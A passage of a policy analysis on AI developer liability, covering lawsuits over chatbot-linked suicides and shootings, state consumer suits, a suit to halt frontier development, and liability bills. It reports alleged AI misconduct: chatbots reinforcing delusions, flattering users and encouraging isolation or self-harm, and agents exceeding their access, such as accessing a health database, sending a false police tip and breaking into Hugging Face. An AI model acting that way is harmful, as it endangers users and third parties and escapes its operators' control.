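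On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product as long as the defect arose from its design and not from the ideas or expressions in it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. A missing age check would count as a design defect, for example, but a chatbot's offensive opinion would not.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway wasn't prepared to accept this at that early stage, and wrote that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," Futurism reports. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

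The judge also kept Google in the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's view that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* compares Google to a company that supplies a component for someone else's product. A developer that sells access to its models can therefore end up in court over an app that another company runs.

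Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Garcia would still have had to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her son's death, but the case settled first, along with others in a package covering four states, according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to attract more lawsuits. He thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry." The plaintiffs' hopes may still prove false, but the industry's extinction looks unlikely for now, since the largest developers have kept growing as the number of lawsuits has increased.

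### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in the spring of 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They said ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

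OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. In November 2025, it told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also blamed his misuse of the service (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

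Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, but they made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had helped cause the state of mind that led to it. OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that it had built a safeguard that often worked. The plaintiffs could use the same referrals to argue that the system had detected the danger many times while the conversations continued.

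No jury has heard these arguments. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge put *Raine* and eleven other suits under common management (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The judge also barred further challenges to the complaints until the coordinated cases had a trial judge. Coordination saves the courts from deciding the same questions twelve times, but it made the Raines, who sued in August 2025, wait for families who sued months later.

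The plaintiffs who asked for coordination focus their petition on features that OpenAI chose. They object to a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and the chatbot's tendency to affirm what users feel. One case concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who started using ChatGPT for homework. The plaintiffs allege that, after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model, the chatbot encouraged him to withdraw from other people before his suicide (McGuireWoods, 2025).

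In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits, then about two dozen, might soon double, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

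### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Social media plaintiffs have taken a similar argument about design to a jury. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child.

Section 230 would have blocked much of a claim about the videos and posts the plaintiff saw, because other users had made them. Her lawyers therefore concentrated on features the companies had designed themselves, such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. She still had to persuade the jury that these features had harmed her, and that the cause wasn't simply the content or her life at home.

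The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it showed AI plaintiffs that jurors may accept a claim about design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the court in *Garcia* had already applied the reasoning of the social media cases to a chatbot. More social media trials are coming. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reports that in February a federal judge in Oakland refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, which resemble those of more than 1,000 other districts.

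AI developers are in a weaker position than social networks in one respect, because the model writes the harmful words itself. But this also makes design harder to separate from content. A jury can consider endless scrolling without judging any particular video. A chatbot's tendency to flatter people appears only in its replies, so a developer can argue that a claim about flattery is really a claim about speech. Conway's distinction between design and expression works well for age checks but much less well for a model's personality.

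### Users who hurt other people

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reports. According to Litigation Conferences' *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Update* (2025), this appears to be the first American wrongful death suit to connect AI with a homicide, and causation will probably be hard to prove. Soelberg already had delusions when he talked to the chatbot, so a jury would have to decide how much it added to them.

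Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to stop that case because of the one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that both cases could continue, although some headlines made this sound like a ruling on OpenAI's responsibility.

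#### A stalker's account

On the same day, a state judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked. His former girlfriend, who is suing anonymously, says he used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. The temporary order ran until 6 May, when the court was to consider a longer one, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

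The woman had complained to OpenAI before she sued. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes her allegation that she named the man, described the false clinical reports he was writing about her, and asked the company to intervene. According to her complaint, as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action.

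If she can prove this, foreseeability should be much easier to establish than in the Adams case, because OpenAI knew who the user was and whom he was targeting. The remedy was also modest, since locking one account takes a developer almost no effort and doesn't require it to redesign its model or monitor other users.

#### The shooting at Florida State University

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Victims and relatives have sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT encouraged the attack or helped him plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits. It argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

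The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Other survivors sued over the summer, and *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes one of their cases. Another complaint, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026), opens by quoting Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." The comparison doesn't help much in a civil case, where the plaintiff must show what OpenAI itself did wrong.

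#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The largest group of suits followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the attacker killed eight people and injured dozens before committing suicide. Seven families sued OpenAI in California that April, alleging that ChatGPT's design was inherently dangerous and that the company had chosen not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).

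In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI flagged and banned the attacker's account, which had repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to call the police but decided against it. These details come from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that plaintiffs who sued in September also allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account, and that OpenAI disputes this.

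In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special duty to warn and says that the plaintiffs quote selectively from the conversations. By its count, ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It adds that the attacker disliked a new version of ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 and then reduced their use by over 90 percent. If that is right, it would weaken the case on causation, since the shooting came months later. But it would also mean that someone whose account OpenAI had banned in June was still using ChatGPT that autumn.

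There are good reasons not to treat a chatbot company like a therapist. A therapist has a limited number of patients and is trained to judge threats. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition in the California cases. A filter that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce more than 700,000 false alarms. Reporting all of them could send police to many novelists and unhappy teenagers. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, even when it could direct them to help.

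These objections are weaker against a duty that begins only after employees have read the conversations and concluded that the danger is serious. Such a duty wouldn't require a company to report every alarm. But it could encourage companies to review fewer accounts, since they would then learn of fewer dangers they had to act on. A court that adopted it would probably also need to expect companies to do a reasonable amount of review.

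The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which is harder to prove because it generally requires knowing and substantial help with the wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim under a federal terrorism statute against social media companies whose services the Islamic State had used. The justices saw no sign that the companies had given the attack any special assistance. ChatGPT replies to each user individually, so the plaintiffs have a somewhat better argument if its replies helped with the plan. They would still have to show that OpenAI knew enough about the plan.

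Judge Jacqueline Corley has ruled that most of the chat records in the complaints can become public, despite OpenAI's objections about privacy and a continuing police investigation. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

### The suits by nine states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of the company a few weeks earlier (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in its own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and Florida's suit raises similar concerns.

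The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and they complain about agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

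OpenAI has responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The new version may limit future harm, but it doesn't address the allegation that earlier statements were false.

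The suits rest on state consumer protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). Many such laws let a state seek penalties for a misleading statement without proving that it caused a particular injury. Proving that link is the hardest part of the families' cases. Iowa has to show that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, but not that a certain teenager would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

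Such cases can lead to large settlements. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, as is Uthmeier. The Republican White House has asked Congress to limit the kind of state power they are using, although it also wants to preserve general consumer protection laws.

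### A suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

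The nonprofits start with past incidents, such as an OpenAI agent accessing an Australian health database and an Anthropic model sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. They then cite the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

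California's law is well suited to a case about future danger because a court can issue an injunction before a catastrophe happens. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it diverted resources to respond to the practice. The nonprofits may therefore meet it, but they will need to show real costs.

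The remedy is the weakest part of the case. A judge who ordered a halt would have to define a frontier model, decide which research could continue and supervise five rival companies. Legislators are better placed to make those choices, and a halt in California might move the work elsewhere. The incidents in the complaint would more easily justify a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents that have any route to the internet.

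### Which cases the third-party clause could affect

When someone else commits the crime, the narrow reading of the White House's third-party clause protects a developer only from fines and prosecutions under AI-specific state laws. The broad reading also protects it from damages under general state laws. The table sorts the cases by whether someone other than the developer committed a crime that led to the harm. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes one of them, a suit over a North Carolina woman's alleged plan to murder her husband.

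| Case | Who was harmed | Third party's crime? | Possible effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, *Raine* and Shamblin | The user | No | None, except perhaps for Google in *Garcia* |
| Soelberg's estate | The user | He killed his mother, but the estate is suing over his own death | Probably none |
| Adams's estate | The user's mother | Yes | Broad reading could block it |
| The alleged stalker | His former girlfriend | Yes, as alleged | Broad reading could block it |
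| Florida State University | People on campus | Yes | Broad reading could block the suits |
| Tumbler Ridge | People in the town | Yes | Broad reading could block the suits |
| North Carolina murder plan | The user's husband | Yes, as alleged | Broad reading could block it |
| Nine state suits | Consumers, especially children | Only in some examples | Little, if the charge is deception |
| Suit to stop frontier development | The public | Not in the main incidents | Little |

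Google is a possible exception in *Garcia* because the mother accused Character Technologies, the app maker, of deceptive trade practices. If a court had agreed, Google could have argued that a third party had used its model unlawfully. The case settled, so Google won't need this argument, but another model supplier might.

Five of the incidents in the table involve a third party's crime, and they account for a large share of the lawsuits. On 4 September, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm suits, including 30 new ones over Tumbler Ridge (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Together with the earlier Tumbler Ridge cases and those from Florida State University, suits involving a crime by a user probably made up more than half of the total at that time.

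All five groups of plaintiffs allege that OpenAI itself did something wrong, such as ignoring a warning or designing a chatbot that reinforced delusions, not merely that a criminal used its product. Even the aiding and abetting claim over Tumbler Ridge, which depends most directly on the user's crime, requires proof of what OpenAI knew and did. So if Congress wanted only to keep developers from paying for crimes that were not their fault, the clause would change very little in these cases.

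The narrow reading would not affect any of the five groups of suits, because private plaintiffs brought them under general law. The broad reading could end them all, including the claim of a woman who says she warned OpenAI about a named stalker. Suing in federal court wouldn't help the victims of the two shootings, because federal judges apply state law to ordinary claims for negligence and defective products.

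The Canadian families might also be able to turn to Canadian courts. British Columbia itself sued OpenAI in September, and an American statute that limited the states would not stop a Canadian court from applying Canadian law. Such a statute could therefore leave the victims at Florida State University with fewer rights against an American company than the victims in Tumbler Ridge.

The clause matters less to the public suits. A state that accuses OpenAI of lying about safety is trying to punish the company for its own statements, and the framework would preserve general consumer protection laws. The suit to stop frontier development and Iowa's count on testing agents are more at risk from the White House's separate advice that states should not regulate AI development. The plaintiffs would answer that they are enforcing general business laws. But a California judge who ordered five companies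 to stop training their best models would in practice be regulating AI development, and Congress could easily write a statute to prevent such an order.

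## Which bills would narrow or widen developers' liability?

Members of Congress have introduced some bills to shield AI developers from lawsuits and others to make developers easier to sue, but Congress had enacted neither kind by early December 2026. None of the main proposals copies the White House's clause on third parties. The proposal that would widen liability in the most ways came from a Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, two days before the White House released its framework.

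In the table, the first two proposals would protect developers and the last two would expose them.

| Proposal | Who could sue the developer | What they would have to prove | Main condition or defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Clients harmed by an AI error in a professional's work | Recklessness or willful misconduct | The developer must have published details of the model and its limits |
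| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Victims of a "critical harm" from a frontier model | Intent or recklessness | The developer must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Anyone harmed, state attorneys general, the US Attorney General | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | No strict liability for harm caused solely by a deployer's major changes |
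| Blackburn's draft (US Senate, 2026) | Private parties, state attorneys general, the US Attorney General | Similar product claims | A deployer that changes or misuses the system can be liable too |

### Protection in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025. The bill covers errors by AI products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work for clients.

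If a doctor relied on an AI tool that misread a scan, the injured patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice. To gain immunity, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the tool: a model card describing its training data, tests and limitations, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the tool's known failures. A reckless developer would get no immunity. The developer would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and would lose immunity for any harm that a late update caused.

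The argument for this is that professionals can check their tools only if developers admit what the tools get wrong. Courts treat prescription drugs similarly: a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The RISE Act goes further and would also block claims that the developer built the tool carelessly. A developer that published an honest list of failures would then have less reason to fix them, although hospitals might refuse to buy the tool.

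The act would not have helped OpenAI in the suits over suicides and shootings, because the ChatGPT users in those cases were not professionals serving clients.

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, proposed limiting developers' liability for much larger disasters. His SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify by publishing a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

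The critical harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, and a bad actor's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill, saying it focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems". PPC Land, a marketing news site, called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

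Oddly, the bill would let families sue a developer whose negligence led to three deaths, but not one whose negligence led to 300. If the concern is that damages on that scale could bankrupt a developer and exceed what insurers would cover, a cap on total damages would solve that problem and still give developers a reason to be careful. Publishing a safety plan also doesn't show that the plan is any good.

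Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a weak approach to corporate liability and unlikely to pass. The state senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, and it has stalled there, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois legislators instead approved a bill that requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the state would enforce that law and private citizens could not sue under it.

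Another Illinois proposal, SB 3261, would widen liability. Fortune reports that it would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

### Suing over AI as a defective product

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025. It would let anyone harmed by an AI system sue the developer in federal court, individually or as part of a class action. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue too, though only the latter could seek civil penalties. The plaintiff would have to prove that one of four things caused the harm:

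- The developer did not take reasonable care over the design.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to warn of a risk it knew about or should have foreseen.
- The product did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone "used or misused" it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

The last claim is a form of strict liability.

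The AI LEAD Act's use of the word "misused" puts it at odds with the White House's third-party clause. Voice-cloning scams are common, so a grandmother who lost $9,000 to one could argue that the tool's developer should have foreseen the misuse. She wouldn't need to have bought or used the tool. The scammer's crime would matter to the argument about causation, but it would not automatically end her case, whereas it could under the broad reading of the clause. Congress could pass both, because the clause would restrain only the states and the AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim, but developers would then gain very little from the clause.

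The bill would give developers several defenses. A plaintiff alleging careless design would normally have to prove that the developer could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. That can be harder than in California, where, under one test, the company must justify its design. A developer wouldn't have to warn adults about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to a child. Complying with safety regulations would help a developer's case but not guarantee a win. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to take away the right to sue.

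A deployer could usually leave the case if the developer was in court and able to pay (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. An American start-up that built its product on a foreign model would take on that risk, which might be a reason to choose a domestic model.

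Durbin argues that lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The bill is less radical than his argument might suggest. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces parts of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

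But the bill covers far more than frontier models. It has no minimum company size, and its definition of an AI system includes almost any software that uses a statistical model to make predictions or recommendations. A small company with an app that recommends music would count as a developer. "Harm" includes damage to a person's reputation and a highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". Of these bills, this one comes closest to justifying the White House's worry about open-ended liability.

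Blackburn's discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, lists the same four kinds of product claim, according to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). The 291-page draft would also add to developers' exposure in three ways.

The bill would require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users, ArcaMax reports. It would also declare that training a model on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use, which would help authors and artists sue developers. The White House wants the courts to decide whether it is.

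Finally, the draft would end Section 230 two years after the bill became law, a provision Blackburn took from Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. This would probably affect social networks more than chatbots, because Section 230 likely doesn't protect text that a company's own model writes. Among the large developers, it would affect Meta and Google most, since they also host other people's posts and videos.

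Blackburn's draft would not fully create the "one federal rulebook" she promises. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would preempt certain state AI rules while letting states adopt stronger protections. Developers could therefore face new federal claims without the uniformity that the White House wants in exchange for federal rules.

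### Harm by AI agents

The AI LEAD Act fits some recent incidents poorly. To win a design claim, a plaintiff would have to show that the product was unsafe "at the time of sale or distribution". One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype OpenAI was still testing, so it is hard to identify a time of sale or distribution.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 deal more directly with agents. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. "Third parties" here means the people an agent harms, whereas the third party in the White House's clause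 is the person who breaks the law.

The draft would let people who are harmed seek damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft would therefore complement Trahan's FRONTIER Act. On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell published a separate framework on catastrophic risks.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that it would make both developers and the operators of agents criminally and civilly liable. The state of mind the bill required for liability would determine how far it resolved the doubts about applying current hacking law to autonomous agents. If it punished developers for attacks they could not have foreseen, they might stop testing their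 models for hacking skills, which would make those skills harder to discover before release.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill in July that would address autonomous behavior through product liability. Under the bill, a company could never defend itself by saying that its AI model "acted on its own". A frontier developer would count as the model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. The foreseeability condition would be important for open models. Developers know that people remove safeguards from these models, so an attacker's doing so would hardly be unforeseeable, and the developer would still count as the manufacturer.

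### The exchange the White House explored in June

Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the White House negotiated with senators in June 2026 over a package that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. In return, Congress would have passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. Blackburn, who sponsors the first two bills, led work on the text. Free speech groups objected. Critics of such laws often say that age checks force adults to identify themselves and that broad duties of care lead websites to delete lawful posts.

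The three parts of the package fit the framework's warning about "open-ended liability" to different degrees.

Age verification fits best because the White House recommends "commercially reasonable" age checks. The duty is also fairly specific, although companies could disagree about what is reasonable.

According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the NO FAKES Act would make people liable for certain unauthorized uses of realistic digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. It would exempt other uses, such as news coverage and education, and set up a procedure for removing copies after a complaint. These rules would give companies a reasonable idea of what they must do. The act would override state laws on digital replicas but keep claims that existed on 2 January 2025, so Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act should still apply.

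KOSA fits the White House framework worst. According to Blackburn's office, it would require platforms to take reasonable care over features that increase children's online activity, to prevent and mitigate harms such as mental health disorders. Doctors often can't say what caused a teenager's depression, so a platform could struggle to know when it had done enough. But the version senators introduced in 2025 left enforcement of this duty to the FTC and gave families no new right to sue, so this open-ended standard was unlikely to produce the flood of private lawsuits that the White House fears.

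The House has taken a narrower approach. On 29 June it passed the KIDS Act, which includes a requirement that chatbots tell minors they are talking to an AI. A company can easily tell whether it has complied with this rule, but it would do little about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm after making the disclosure.

Under the package, states could also have lost some AI rules for three years without getting federal ones on the same subject. The state laws at risk include rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, while KOSA and the NO FAKES Act are largely about online platforms and fake recordings. By early December, Congress had not passed the package.

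### Divisions within both parties

Blackburn presented her draft as a way to carry out Trump's December order, and she had been working on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The White House then recommended much stronger protections for companies. Alston & Bird lists developer liability among the notable differences between her draft and the White House framework.

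Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* suggests that the framework was partly meant to counter Blackburn's bill. The newsletter's sources expected Senator Ted Cruz, rather than Blackburn, to lead the push for legislation that follows the White House's approach. Blackburn had criticized Cruz and others for wanting to limit state regulation without a federal law to replace it, according to Roll Call (2026). She has conservative allies. Mike Davis of the pro-Trump Article III Project said in a statement published by her office that "President Trump is leading" and "Senator Blackburn is delivering".

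These Republicans disagree about what threatens the public more. Hawley and Blackburn distrust large technology companies and want people harmed by them to be able to sue. Lummis worries that uncertainty about liability will keep useful AI out of hospitals and law firms, and the White House worries about excessive litigation.

By October, the administration's position had become less clear. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks favored holding developers financially responsible under existing law, arguing that this would work better than new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". But legal experts told Eastland that existing law on cybersecurity and product liability might not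 be strong enough. If they are right, relying on liability would require new legislation of the kind Hawley and Trahan have proposed.

Democrats are less divided in Congress, where Durbin, Murphy and Trahan all want to widen liability, but a Democrat sponsored the Illinois shield. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the White House's framework "230 on testosterone". Democrats won both chambers in November and were then preparing bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They will still need some Republican votes, and Hawley's record suggests they could more easily find a few for liability than for a new regulator.

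### Whether any bill adopts the third-party clause

None of these proposals uses the framework's language barring states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws "targeting the development of AI models". That suspension matches the White House's separate advice on AI development. The draft would have preserved product liability claims. The Senate negotiators' plan would also override state AI laws, but it would give developers a duty of care.

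The Illinois shield comes closest in substance, because it would cover a developer whose model helped someone else build a weapon of mass destruction. But it is a state bill, applies only to extreme harms, and would require the developer to publish its safety plan first. The RISE Act deals with professionals' use of faulty tools, not crimes.

Both shields would also withhold protection from reckless developers, an exception that the White House's clause lacks.

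## Does the framework shield developers by limiting both regulation and lawsuits?

The charge that the framework shields developers by limiting both regulation and lawsuits is largely right about the development of frontier models. It is also right about crimes that people commit with AI, if Congress adopts the broad reading of the third-party clause. It is mostly wrong about finished products in regulated industries and about developers that mislead their customers. The two recommendations are more worrying together than separately, because regulation and lawsuits can each make up for weakness in the other.

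### The critics' case

On the day of the framework's release, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said in the group's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech* that overriding state laws would "effectively mean no U.S. regulation of AI at all", except for rules on non-consensual intimate deepfakes. He reasoned that Congress has passed no national rules to replace the state ones, and that the White House proposed none "of consequence". States, meanwhile, were acting on AI companions for children, workplace monitoring, medical algorithms and AI systems that escape control.

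Representative Don Beyer, who later helped write the SAFE AI Act outline, also objected to preemption without enforceable federal safeguards. He added that the White House "even seeks to limit congressional regulatory action", Common Dreams reports.

Weissman did not mention lawsuits, but the privacy group EPIC did in its criticism of the child-safety proposals. It acknowledged the exceptions for general consumer and child-protection laws, but objected that they omit the privacy and AI laws that states are passing in response to new dangers.

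The two groups' complaints are stronger in combination, because a company that avoids either regulation or lawsuits often still faces the other. The White House advises Congress not to create a body that could set AI safety rules before harm occurs, and it wants to limit some legal claims afterwards. State legislatures could otherwise fill either gap, but the framework would stop them from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's crimes. On the broad reading, a developer could release a model carelessly, break no safety rule, and owe nothing under state law when criminals used it.

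### The supporters' reply

Supporters can answer much of this from the framework's text. The White House would let states enforce general laws against developers and would keep the sector agencies. The third-party clause doesn't cover harm a developer causes by itself, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. The White House also asks Congress for new safety duties on services that minors use, and wants national security agencies to consult developers and plan how to address concerns about frontier models.

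This is a good answer to Weissman's claim that there would be no regulation at all. A lender or medical device maker would still have a federal regulator, and a state could still sue a developer that lied about safety. But the sector agencies have little authority over how a developer trains a model or uses it internally. The security agencies could write a plan, but the White House doesn't propose any power to make a developer follow it.

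The reply also depends on lawsuits remaining a real threat. David Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have themselves argued for relying on existing liability law. It is coherent to rely on courts instead of a regulator, but much less so while asking Congress for a clause that might stop the courts from making developers pay.

### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared regulation and lawsuits in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984. He argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

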